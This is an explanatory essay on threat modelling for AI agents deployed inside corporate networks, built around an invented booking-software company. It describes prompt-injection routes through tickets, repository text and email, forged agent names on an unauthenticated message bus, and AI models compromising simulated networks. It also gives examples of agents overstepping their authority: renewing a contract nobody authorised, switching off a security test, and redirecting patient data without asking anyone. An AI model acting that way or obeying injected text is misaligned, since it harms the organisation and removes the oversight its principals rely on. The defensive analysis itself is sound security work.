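# Threat modelling for internally deployed AI agents on corporate networks

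## What an internally deployed agent is and what a threat model does

An internally deployed agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools inside an organisation's own network, for its staff or its automated processes. Threat modelling means writing down what a system must protect, against whom, and which assumptions it relies on, before deciding which protections to build. Some companies assume that everyone on the network is an identifiable employee, so they design their internal agents to rely on a record of who did what instead of cryptographic proof of identity and encryption. Whether that is enough depends on what the agent can do and who can influence it.

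The word "agent" has no settled definition. In evidence to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, uses it for AI systems that decide what actions to take and then take them, using external tools and services to pursue a user's goals. *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and five other national cyber agencies, describes agents more narrowly, as systems that rely on large language models to reason, plan, decide and act without human intervention. Anthropic's broader definition fits this subject better because many agents inside companies still need a person to approve some of their actions.

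### From an employee's request to the affected system

Larkfield, an invented company, sells booking software to dental clinics. Its support staff use a ticket agent that can read customer tickets, the internal wiki and the code repository, post in the staff chat, and propose code changes. A support employee asks the agent to find out why one clinic's calendar export fails and propose a fix.

Her request first reaches the harness, the software that connects a model to its instructions, tools, data and execution environment. She has signed in through the company's single sign-on, so the harness has her name. In the design that OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes, the system then creates a task, often as a token that ties the work to her, the running agent and a permitted purpose. The harness then assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available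 tools and the employee's words, and sends it to the model. If the model runs on a provider's servers, as it often does, the prompt leaves Larkfield's network along with any company documents the harness has put into it, even if the harness runs on Larkfield's hardware.

The model can only return text, so it cannot open a ticket or a file itself. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request such as "read ticket 4127", which the harness carries out using a credential. OpenAI recommends exchanging the task token for a narrower, short-lived credential that works for one resource and one action, and keeping credentials out of the text that the model sees. The narrower scope matters because many credentials are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them.

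The ticket system is the affected system at this step. It checks the credential, decides whether to allow the read, and returns the ticket. The harness adds the ticket's text to the prompt and calls the model again. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), distinguishes agents from chatbots by this loop, in which the agent may fetch new material for the model many times before it acts or answers. After a few rounds, the ticket agent has read the ticket, two wiki pages and a source file, and the model returns a tool call that opens a proposed change in the repository. By then the prompt contains words from the employee, the colleagues who wrote the wiki, and a customer, and the model has received them all as one run of text.

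The owner of the credential the harness uses can vary, even within one product. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), an agent run inside ChatGPT can use the current user's own connection to an application, where the application supports it. In Slack, the same agent generally uses a shared connection, or one its builder set up, because Slack cannot pause the run to authenticate each person who calls on the agent. When the agent runs in Slack, the application therefore receives requests from a shared account, and the employee can be identified only if another component records their name.

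Anthropic divides an agent into four layers: the model, the tools, the harness, and the environment or container that sets the outer limits. It writes that most security evaluation looks at the model, but that the harness and the environment determine how much damage follows when the model goes wrong. OpenAI points out that the harness doesn't provide isolation by itself. Isolation has to come from the execution environment and the controls around it.

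### How an agent differs from an employee and from ordinary software

OpenAI compares three ways of processing an invoice. An employee checks it against the purchase order and escalates anything odd. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when the input falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, and chooses its own tools. If it finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, it might renew the subscription so that invoice processing can continue, whereas an employee would have asked first and conventional software would have stopped. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, but nobody authorised a new contract.

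The comparison with employees matters most here because companies already tolerate employees with wide access. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the experience of the AI company Perplexity, gives three reasons why this has been tolerable on desktop computers: most users act in good faith, auditing and real-world consequences deter many of the malicious ones, and people act slowly. The paper bases its case for new mechanisms on the third reason, since an agent uses its privileges at machine speed. Deterrence also looks unreliable for agents, because nobody can dismiss or prosecute a program, though a company can still discipline the person who gave it the task.

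An agent differs from conventional software mainly in how it separates code from data. Much of computer security, including the defences against attacks on databases and web pages, depends on never letting outside data run as code. In an agent, plain text acts partly as code, because the words in the prompt influence which tools the harness calls. Li and colleagues see no binary line between code and data at this level. This makes prompt injection possible, where text that an agent reads acts as an instruction against the wishes of the person it acts for. An agent's behaviour is also non-deterministic, so it is hard to list in advance the states that the system can reach.

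An agent can still be the right choice for Larkfield, but its extra flexibility adds risk, and some tasks do not need it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes, because these alternatives may carry less risk than an agent.

### The parts of a threat model

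*Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a manual for people who write internet standards, defines a threat model as a description of the capabilities that designers assume an attacker has, including information, computing power and control over the system. Designers use it to identify the threats that concern them and to put others explicitly out of scope. They need to exclude some threats because an attacker with enough dedication and resources can defeat nearly every system, so designers who exclude nothing cannot show that their design has succeeded.

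A full threat model has four parts. One is the assets, the things worth protecting, which at Larkfield include customer records, source code, credentials and the production systems that the clinics use. Souppaya and Scarfone (2016) start with the assets in *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling*, selecting particular data and then modelling both the attack and the defence around it.

The adversaries are the parties who might do harm, and each has a set of abilities. Rescorla and Korver sort attacks on a network by the ability they require. A passive attacker only reads traffic, while an active one can also write to the network and forge the sender's address. With agents, an adversary may also be able to put text in front of a model, an ability Rescorla and Korver had no reason to include. For example, a Larkfield customer can't read or forge packets on the company's network but does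 write part of the ticket agent's prompt.

Trust assumptions are whatever the design relies on without checking. *Computer Security in the Real World* (Lampson, 2004) uses the standard term "trusted computing base" for the hardware, software and settings that a system's security depends on. A stricter security goal can enlarge this base. In Lampson's example, an office network's only rule is that machines may reach the web and no other internet service, so the trusted base is just the firewall. If the company adds a rule that no downloaded software may run, the base also includes every browser and its settings.

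Finally, the goals are what must stay true as long as the adversaries have only the abilities assumed and the trust assumptions hold. A threat model is easy to misread when someone quotes its goals without its assumptions. The usual model for the internet, as Rescorla and Korver describe it, assumes that the computers at both ends are uncompromised and that the attacker controls nearly everything in between, so a packet bearing a trusted machine's name is no assurance that the machine sent it. A model that trusts the internal network and relies on tracing actions afterwards assumes nearly the opposite about what lies in between, and under that model the same packet is good evidence that the machine sent it.

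A threat model for an internally deployed agent needs to list the agent itself as an adversary, even if it has not malfunctioned or been compromised, because it can still do harm within its permissions. Anthropic argues that NIST's existing frameworks cover outside attackers and people who deliberately misuse a system, but omit this case. A threat model that also omits it will include no controls for such an agent.

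OpenAI adds a method of tracing the path from low-trust input to a consequential effect and finding the independent control that limits the effect. Its example resembles Larkfield's ticket agent. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the repository contains text instructing the agent to install an unapproved dependency and switch off a security test. The agent may well try. If the repository's own rules block the unsafe change, and the agent can propose code but not merge it, the attempt wastes some time but the change does not reach production. An agent's blast radius is the damage it can still do with such controls in place.

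### Goals, and four words that people run together

Three security goals bear on whether records can replace proof. Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people and programs that should have it. Rescorla and Korver define data integrity narrowly, to mean that the data someone receives is the data the sender sent. Lampson defines integrity more broadly, as control over how information changes and how resources are used. An instruction that arrives unaltered but leads an agent to make a production change nobody wanted satisfies the first definition of integrity and violates the second. Encryption and digital signatures can provide only the narrow kind.

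Attribution, which Lampson lists as accountability, is the ability to say afterwards who did what. It also has a more demanding version, non-repudiation, which requires a record that would convince a third party even if the person denies the action. Rescorla and Korver warn that this is very hard to achieve in practice. A log that is good enough to show a team leader why a server restarted may be worthless as evidence at a disciplinary hearing. Lampson also lists availability, meaning prompt access to information and resources, which mostly depends on preventing crashes and sharing out capacity.

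Even confidentiality is harder to define for an agent. Anthropic imagines one that has no access to the personnel system but can work out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage, all of which it is allowed to read. Booth and colleagues leave open the general questions of how a company should judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user may see the result.

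Four operations serve these goals:

- Identification attaches a name to a request.
- Authentication establishes that the name belongs to whoever or whatever sent the request.
- Authorization decides whether a requester of that name may take this particular action.
- Audit keeps a record of requests and decisions, so that somebody can later work out what happened and why.

Lampson places the middle two in a guard, a component that stands between the requester and the resource and logs its decisions. He calls the requester a principal. With agents, the program that sends a request is often acting for someone else, so it helps to reserve "principal" for the person, organisation or program on whose authority an action is taken. The delegation chain is the record of who passed authority to whom, from the first principal to the agent that acted.

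A system can have some of the four operations without the others. A traceable identity is a name attached to each action so that someone can attribute the action later, whether or not anyone proved the name at the time. It supplies identification and audit. Strong authentication is cryptographic proof, at the time of the request, that the requester holds a key or credential bound to the claimed identity. When the requester is a running program, the identity it proves this way is a workload identity. Even the strongest authentication does not determine what the requester is authorized to do. OpenAI similarly warns that a credential for the running agent does not amount to authority for the task.

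### Larkfield's second agent and the company's trust boundaries

Larkfield also runs a deployment agent, which installs new versions, edits settings and restarts services on production systems. Booth and colleagues propose to study agents in automated deployment, among other use cases. Larkfield's two agents exchange messages over an internal service. Any program on the network can send a message through it, and each sender writes its own name in a header. Messages travel unencrypted, and the service logs the header, the text and the time.

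A trust boundary is a line where data or requests pass between parties that the company trusts to different degrees, so one would expect a check there. Larkfield's outermost boundary separates the company from its customers, whose text crosses it whenever they file a ticket. A second separates Larkfield from the model provider, which receives the prompts and returns the text that directs both agents. A third separates employees from the ticket agent, with single sign-on between them. A fourth surrounds the repository, where the ticket agent's credential allows it to propose a change and an engineer decides whether to accept it. A fifth surrounds the production systems, which accept the deployment agent's credential.

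The last boundary is between the two agents, and the message service checks nothing there. Suppose the ticket agent concludes that the clinic's export is failing because a background process has hung, and it messages the deployment agent to ask for a restart. The deployment agent's harness puts the message into a prompt, the model returns a tool call, and the harness executes it with the deployment agent's own credential. The production system receives a valid request from a program authorized to make it. The message log shows the name "ticket-agent" because the sender wrote that name. Neither the request nor the log identifies the support employee or the customer whose ticket led to the restart.

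Li and colleagues call it implicit delegation when one agent triggers another's actions without a clear chain of authorization. Anthropic sees a significant unsolved problem in deciding which permissions the second agent should inherit when it takes over a task, and the answer will differ a good deal between architectures.

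## The restricted threat model and the argument for trusting the internal network

Larkfield's message service accepts whatever name a sender writes in the header, and it carries every message unencrypted. The engineer who built it that way could defend the choice by pointing to who is on the network. Her defence is the restricted threat model, which treats the internal network and its users as trusted and relies on tracing actions afterwards. It has five premises:

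1. Only employees and the company's own systems can reach the agent service.
2. The company can identify its employees and deter them from misuse.
3. An agent acts for the person whose name it bears.
4. The people who write text inside the network have no hostile intent.
5. Harm shows in the records, and staff can undo it in time.

She concludes that traceable identity suffices, so the service needs neither strong authentication nor encryption.

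Encryption protects a message from people who can read the traffic. If premise 1 holds, only colleagues can read it, and premise 2 gives them a reason not to abuse what they read. The same two premises make a forged name unlikely, because only an employee could forge one and would risk discovery by doing so. Premises 3 and 4 connect the name to the action, since even a genuine name in the log is poor evidence of responsibility if the agent did something that person never wanted, or if somebody else's text steered it. Premise 5 covers whatever still goes wrong.

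Premise 2 also depends on premise 1, because a company can dismiss an employee but not a stranger who has got onto the network.

This argument is a reconstruction, since no published source appears to defend all five premises together. The nearest statement is in a critical blog post, tianpan.co's *Internal AI Tools vs. External AI Products* (2026). It describes a common view that internal tools need less safety work because employees are trusted users, the damage stays contained, and a Slack message can fix any problem. The post calls this view dangerously wrong. An opponent's summary may leave out a position's best reasons, so designs that adopt parts of the argument in practice are also worth examining.

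### Designs that adopt part of the argument

The clearest case is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to tools and data. An MCP server offers tools, such as a search of the customer database, and the harness calls them. Authorization is optional under the MCP specification. Servers that support it over the web should follow OAuth, a widely used framework for issuing access tokens, but a server that doesn't check credentials still complies with the specification.

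*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the protocol's origins as a tool for local use. In local mode, the AI application starts the server as a program on the same machine and exchanges messages with it directly, so both are inside one trust boundary. In remote mode, the server is a network service with the same security needs as any other web application. The first release did not require authentication for remote servers. A March 2025 revision added OAuth, and later revisions tightened it, for example by requiring servers to check that a token names them as its intended recipient. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these rapid changes may help explain the uneven security they found.

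Premise 1 appears almost word for word in Censys' study *MCP Servers on the Internet*, which describes MCP servers as generally meant to run locally or within a trusted network boundary. However, Censys, a company that scans the internet for reachable machines, counted 12,520 internet-accessible MCP services on 28 April 2026. About 90 of them advertised tools with names such as "run_command". Zhou and colleagues examined how callers were authenticated on 7,973 servers they had confirmed were live. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without authentication, 29% relied on a static token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth.

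Two security vendors report similar exposure. TrendAI's *MCP Security* counts 492 servers with neither client authentication nor traffic encryption, the combination the restricted model permits. In *Exposing the Unseen*, Goldberg identified 1,862 exposed servers and checked 119 by hand. All 119 listed their tools to anyone who asked.

I would be careful about reading these numbers as a count of careless companies.

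Most of the unauthenticated servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations, and Censys suspects that the most alarming one it found, which listed what looked like production keys, is a decoy. Such scans also detect only internet-facing servers, so the share of internal servers without authentication is unknown. It could easily be higher, because premise 1 gives operators a reason not to require authentication.

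Other designs each share one assumption with the restricted model. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes an architecture for agents that work across organisations. The architecture is meant to make every action traceable afterwards, and it does not cover encryption of traffic between organisations. But it requires identifiers that other organisations can verify, and its list of threats includes malicious insiders and stolen certificates. According to *VET Your Agent* (2025), several industry schemes that give agent services cryptographic credentials, including Google's Agent-to-Agent framework, assume an honest host, meaning that the machine running the agent does not forge the agent's actions.

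*KedgeFlow* (2026), a control layer for enterprise agents, makes nearly the opposite assumption, that an attacker may control everything the agent proposes. It keeps the credentials for changing a protected system away from the agent's runtime. It still trusts some parts of the system without checking them, including the gateway, the credential broker and the policy administrators. A company can list and guard those parts much more easily than every laptop and program on an internal network.

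### What the restricted model saves

Trusting the internal network saves Larkfield substantial work. To replace the names in its message headers with workload identities, Larkfield would have to issue a key to every program that sends messages, renew each key before it expires, revoke it when the program is retired, and change the programs themselves. This is manageable for two agents but much harder for two hundred. Keys can also leak, and an expired certificate can stop a service without any attacker. The work is not yet routine for agents, since Booth and colleagues list how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys among their open questions.

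Companies also want to move quickly. In NIST's post *Back to the Future*, Fisher and Galluzzo, two of the same authors, call it understandable that companies under pressure to show a return on AI put features before security. They acknowledge that a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a first version working. But they object that the basic standards for something better already exist, so a company that falls back on old habits will bring back weaknesses that the field has spent decades trying to remove.

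Unencrypted messages are also easier to debug. When the ticket agent requests the wrong restart, a Larkfield engineer can read the exchange as it crosses the network and resend a message by hand. If the messages were encrypted, she would need logging at both ends. Easy debugging matters more for agents than for ordinary software because agents are non-deterministic.

A better argument for the restricted model is that security teams should address the most likely threats first. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, names a data leak as the most likely threat for many organisations, caused by personal agents that connect separate systems with too little oversight. Strong authentication and encryption do not stop an agent from carrying data between two systems it is authorized to use. A company with one security engineer could reasonably have her review what its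 agents can reach before she sets up certificates, but this argument does not justify skipping them.

### NIST's enterprise scope and its open question

NIST's concept paper of February 2026 might seem to support the restricted model, because NIST also treats the internal agent as the more manageable case. Booth and colleagues propose a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. They limit it to agents in enterprises, where an organisation can keep greater control over the agents and the systems they access, and greater visibility into both. They exclude external agents from untrusted sources, at least at first.

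Yet Booth and colleagues ask what counts as strong authentication for an AI agent, and how to bind an agent's identity to a human one. They treat greater control as a reason to start with enterprise agents, but do not suggest that it removes the need for proof.

Agents are hard to identify because they have nothing like a person's body to tie an identity to. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that anyone with access to a container image, a model checkpoint or an API key can copy an agent indefinitely, and nothing cryptographic distinguishes the copies. Standards bodies have mostly responded by treating agents as workloads. One common method is mutual TLS, in which the programs at both ends of a connection prove their identities with certificates, but this covers only that connection. If a request passes through a coordinating program and then a tool gateway, the system at the far end cannot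 identify who started it. A company that wants to abandon the restricted threat model therefore has good components to build with, but no complete and settled replacement.

NIST has not yet supplied one. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a 10 November conference session on the planned project, reports that the concept paper drew over 600 formal responses. In mid-November, the project page at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the status as "Soliciting Comments". The centre had released a summary of the responses and an online resource hub, and was taking feedback on a rolling basis, but a draft project description was still to come. It had also renamed the project, replacing "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence".

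### Premise 1 and the network perimeter

Premise 1 comes from the perimeter model, an older way of securing offices. A firewall separates the company's network from the internet, staff outside connect through a gateway, and internal services treat requests from inside the network as legitimate without separate authentication.

Google moved away from trusting its internal network in a programme called BeyondCorp. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) describes a company without a privileged internal network, where access depends on the user and the device. An employee at a desk in a Google building goes through the same checks as one in a café, and Google authenticates, authorizes and encrypts all access to its internal applications.

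Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) turned the same idea into general guidance for NIST in *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207). Under zero trust, a request gains no trust from its network location, and the system checks every request. They criticise perimeter defences because an attacker who gets past the perimeter can then move unhindered to other systems, which security specialists call lateral movement. Booth and colleagues include this document among the guidelines for their project, so NIST rejects premise 1 from the start in its work on enterprise agents.

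However, a principle is not evidence that outsiders get in, and a small company may doubt that it needs Google's architecture. The premise that the internal network keeps outsiders out can fail in several ways, some of which don't require a skilled attacker.

One is a simple mistake. One of the unauthenticated servers that Zhou and colleagues examined was for managing customer relations. Its owner had intended it as an internal service, but it was reachable from the internet. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 company records, including customers' names, phone numbers and addresses. Authentication would have made the exposure far less serious, but without it the secrecy of those records depended entirely on the network's settings.

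Stolen credentials are another way in, because a perimeter admits anyone with a valid login. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that serves a company's developers and holds company-wide credentials. An attacker who takes over one developer's account can tell the agent to fetch sensitive material and send it out, including material the developer could not have opened directly.

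Fisher and Galluzzo write that the loss and misuse of static, long-lived tokens has been the root cause of many substantial security incidents, and that people often leave such credentials unprotected in configuration files and logs. Their post is good evidence that attackers can exploit exposed tokens, but it is weak evidence of how often they do because it gives no counts.

Premise 1 can also be literally true and still mislead. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, describes a developer who writes her own agent, gives it tools that run commands, and perhaps connects it to a model through a relay the company does not know about. Although she is an employee and hides nothing, the text that directs her agent comes from an outside service, and the company does not know the agent exists.

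### What an intruder can do from inside

An attacker's first foothold may be a machine of little value, so the danger depends on how far the attacker can get from there. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far AI models get on simulated corporate networks. The simulations begin at the point of initial network access, so the results show what can follow a break-in but are little evidence of how likely one is.

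AISI's earlier test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human around 20 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports the later results for the same network. AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, and published its results on 1 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

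| Reported | Simulated network | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

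Zero Energy has single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. Its designers did not plant a route for the models to find. The models' goal was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching, and one of the usual Windows protections was off. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most real ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who said that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. He also said that the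 simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. The safeguards may not protect companies for long. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, AISI thinks that comparable abilities may appear in 2027 in models that anyone can download.

A setup error in the test let the models reach more internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though they still had no login credentials. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute's description of this as "a position of assumed compromise". The error makes the result less informative about breaking in from outside, but more relevant to premise 1, which rules out a hostile party that can reach internal services without a login. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed more than half a day to reach its goal from that position. At Larkfield,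 an intruder in the same position could write "ticket-agent" in a header and ask the deployment agent to change a production system, and the agent might well do it.

Zero Energy had single sign-on and protected traffic, and both Astra models got through anyway. An engineer who favours the restricted model could reasonably cite this result, which shows that such controls are not sufficient against an attacker this capable. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time against the same network, and the longer an intrusion takes, the more time a security team has to notice it, whereas a service that accepts any name gives the team almost no time.

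Premise 1 is closest to true when very little can reach the agent service. In MCP's local mode, for example, only the application that started the server can send it messages. A company can also limit access by putting a service on a small, separate network segment, though this protects the service only as well as the controls on entry to that segment. Larkfield has done neither, and any program on its network can reach the message service, so its engineer can claim at most that a sender is probably an employee or a company system.

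## The adversaries an internal agent can face

A sender who is a genuine employee or company system can still do harm, and some people who can harm Larkfield through its agents never send a message on its network. It is practical to sort these adversaries by the access they start with, because a company can list who has which access but can only guess at motives. "Adversary" here includes people and programs with no hostile intent, since they can do the same damage.

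The restricted threat model relies on identification to deter misuse. Identification can deter someone who knows that an action is forbidden, expects the record to be traced to them and has something to lose if it is. Few of the adversaries below meet all three conditions.

### Outsiders

An outsider who can only write text has the least access. At Larkfield, this could be anyone who files a ticket. Such an attacker would usually want the agent to send out data or take an action that the attacker cannot take directly. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a variant of the EchoLeak attack in which a stranger's email contains hidden instructions. When an employee later asks Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot uses the employee's permissions to send earlier messages and attachments outside the company. The record then points to the employee, so the risk of being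 identified does little to deter the stranger.

An outsider with a foothold controls one machine inside the network, such as a sales laptop with malware on it. The intruder will probably use it to look for something more valuable, such as customer records to sell or systems to hold to ransom. The risk of being identified is a weak deterrent here too, because tracing the intruder's messages may lead only to the laptop's owner.

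### Employees and administrators

A careless employee has legitimate access and only wants to finish her work. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for signing in to online services, told NIST that the most pressing threat to agent systems today is people sharing their own passwords, keys and session cookies with agents. The agent's actions then look exactly like the person's in the audit records. The risk of being identified hardly deters a careless employee, because she does not think she is doing anything wrong.

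A malicious employee may have the same access but wants something the company forbids, such as a copy of the customer list before joining a competitor. Identifying who made a request works best against this adversary, who knows the rules and has a job to lose. It works less well against someone who is about to leave or who can put a colleague's name on the request, as anyone at Larkfield can.

A malicious administrator can change the harness, the agent's standing instructions, its credentials and often the log. Administrators may have the same aims as other employees, but they have a better chance of hiding them. A log deters an administrator only if someone else controls it, which is difficult to arrange. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* describes a design in which the organisation signs each log entry with its key, and each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one. A short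 test detected changes to existing entries but not the deletion of entries from the end. Anyone who holds the signing key could also write a different history that passes the same checks.

If the agent runs on rented machines, this class also includes the cloud provider's administrators, whose names Larkfield may never learn. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) design for an adversary who controls the provider's operating systems, network and storage.

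### Suppliers, other agents and the agent itself

A supplier already controls code that the harness runs or text that the model reads. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, treats a compromised tool as two threats, because it can run malicious code and its output can carry instructions into the prompt. The model's supplier has even more influence, since the model's text determines the tool calls. A supplier may want to collect customers' data, or an attacker may have broken into the supplier to reach its customers. Contracts and reputation can deter an established supplier, but not an intruder in its systems or a stranger who publishes a free tool under an invented name.

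Another agent can cause harm through any channel on which the receiving agent accepts messages. It may pass on an attacker's instruction or a mistake. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a monitoring agent misreads ordinary traffic as a coordinated attack, and the defence agents that receive its alert shut down systems that were working normally. Logging the monitoring agent's name helps staff trace the false alert but has no deterrent effect.

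The agent itself starts with every permission and credential the company gave it. It does harm by carrying out a task in a way its principal did not want. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) counts this as a security risk even when nobody has tampered with the model. One form is specification gaming, where a system meets its objective as written but defeats the purpose. Identifying the agent may, at most, encourage the person who set the task to watch it more closely.

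Of these eight classes, identification reliably deters only malicious employees who expect to stay, and perhaps established suppliers. Premise 2 of the restricted model, that the company can identify its employees and deter them from misuse, therefore gives the engineer's argument much less support than it needs.

### Four causes of the same log entry

Suppose that Larkfield's deployment agent changes the destination of a clinic's nightly calendar export, and patients' appointments start going to a server that nobody recognises. The message log has one relevant entry. It gives the time, the name "ticket-agent" and a request to send the export to the new address. At least four adversaries could have caused it:

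- A stranger posing as the clinic files a ticket asking for the new address, and the ticket agent passes the request on.
- An intruder on a sales laptop sends the message directly and writes "ticket-agent" in the header.
- A support employee who wants the data tells the ticket agent to request the change.
- The ticket agent, whose only task is to get a failing export working, finds the address of an abandoned test server on the wiki and requests the change without asking anyone.

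Larkfield needs to know which of these happened because the remedies differ. It would take a laptop off the network to stop an intruder, hold a disciplinary hearing for a dishonest employee, or narrow the agent's permissions if the agent had improvised. If the stranger wrote the ticket, staff need to warn the clinic and check what other requests the agent has passed on. A manager who guesses wrong could dismiss an innocent person while the intruder keeps sending messages.

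Cryptographic proof of the sender would expose the intruder, unless the intruder had stolen the ticket agent's key. It would not distinguish between the other three explanations, because the ticket agent did send the message in each of them. Larkfield would also need the delegation chain to find out who started the task, and a copy of the prompt to find out where the address came from. Even the full prompt might not show whether an employee who forwarded a suspicious ticket knew what was in it.

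Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 discussed how the usual monitoring of networks, machines and identities may miss prompt injection and unauthorised actions by agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident, because AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions.

### What published threat models include and exclude

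Published threat models cover different parts of this range. The widely used *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), from the software security non-profit OWASP, lists ten risks and links most of them to real incidents or demonstrated attacks. It is not a full threat model, but companies can easily use it as one.

| Source | Included | Excluded or assumed |
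|---|---|---|
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | Outside attackers, malicious insiders, compromised or colluding agents, stolen certificates, replaced models, altered tools, prompt injection | Encryption between organisations; availability under load; a host that falsifies reports about its agents |
| Bodea and colleagues | A hostile cloud operator; other customers of the same cloud; models, tools and other agents until the system has checked them | Later compromise of a checked component; physical, side-channel and denial-of-service attacks |
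| Sotiropoulos and colleagues | Hijacked goals, misused tools and privileges, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, rogue agents | No separate entry for a malicious employee or administrator |
| Frontier Model Forum | Prompt injection, memory poisoning, compromised tools; accidental harm, more briefly | Criminals who use agents to carry out cyberattacks |
| NIST | Hostile data, planted backdoors, harmful behaviour by uncompromised models | Flaws shared with other software, such as weak authentication; agents used for cyberattacks |

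ATI covers a wide range of adversaries, but its results show that it does not stop all of them. Each agent signs its requests with its own key, and its organisation issues a certificate for that key. Before the model runs, ATI compares the model, the tools and the standing instructions with approved versions. It then checks each tool call against a few fixed rules, such as that another organisation may read records but not change them, and logs the calls it allows.

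*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* reports tests of these checks in a simulation with five language models. Across the 11 attacks that ran at every stage, the share that failed rose from 40% with no defence to 80% with all the checks on. The improvement was large where a check matched the attack exactly. The failure rate for requests from an outsider without credentials rose from 20% to 100%, and ATI caught every secretly replaced model, up from none.

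The checks made little difference to other attacks. Prompt injection failed 51% of the time without the checks and 52% with them. An attack in which one request combines private data from two offices failed 31% of the time without them and 32% with them, although the log flags it for review. The malicious insider failed 96% of the time without the checks and 81% with them, a difference that the paper treats as noise. The tested models were small and are now old, so current agents may give different percentages, but checking a signature cannot reveal a hostile sentence in a genuine document, whichever model reads it.

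Leaving out encryption did ATI no harm in this experiment, because all eight simulated organisations ran in a single process and no message crossed a network. In a real deployment, someone on the network route could read a request even if it was correctly signed. The paper also says that the lack of verifiable agent identities does not matter inside one deployment, where every agent is trusted by default. That assumption is close to the restricted model and fits poorly with a threat list that includes malicious insiders and compromised agents.

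Bodea and colleagues assume nearly the reverse of the restricted model. Their system, Omega, runs agents on hardware that protects memory from the machine's operator. It treats every model, tool and other agent as untrusted until it has compared a cryptographic fingerprint of that component with an approved one. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component behaves as expected after this check, so their threat model doesn't cover a tool that an attacker takes over later. Their listed adversaries also don't include employees who misuse their right to submit tasks.

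The OWASP list sorts risks by what goes wrong instead of who causes it. Its entry on insecure communication between agents includes missing encryption and missing sender authentication. Larkfield's message service lacks both, and the entry applies whether an intruder or an employee exploits the gaps. The entry on rogue agents treats the agent as the insider threat. Several entries could apply to a dishonest employee, but none would prompt a company to ask what such an employee could do with its agents.

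A definition can also exclude an adversary, which is easy to miss. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST and two other US agencies released guidance in October 2026 on incidents in which AI agents act without instruction. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga argues that the guidance excludes actions caused by prompt injection or a backdoored model because it counts them as instructed. The narrow definition may suit the guidance's main audience, organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, but it would be a poor fit for Larkfield, whose ticket agent reads text from strangers all day.

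### Where respondents to NIST agreed and disagreed

In January 2026, NIST asked developers, companies and researchers about the security of agents, including how threats differ between internal and external deployment. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in May, reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that these concerns are a barrier to adoption. Respondents also widely agreed that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting.

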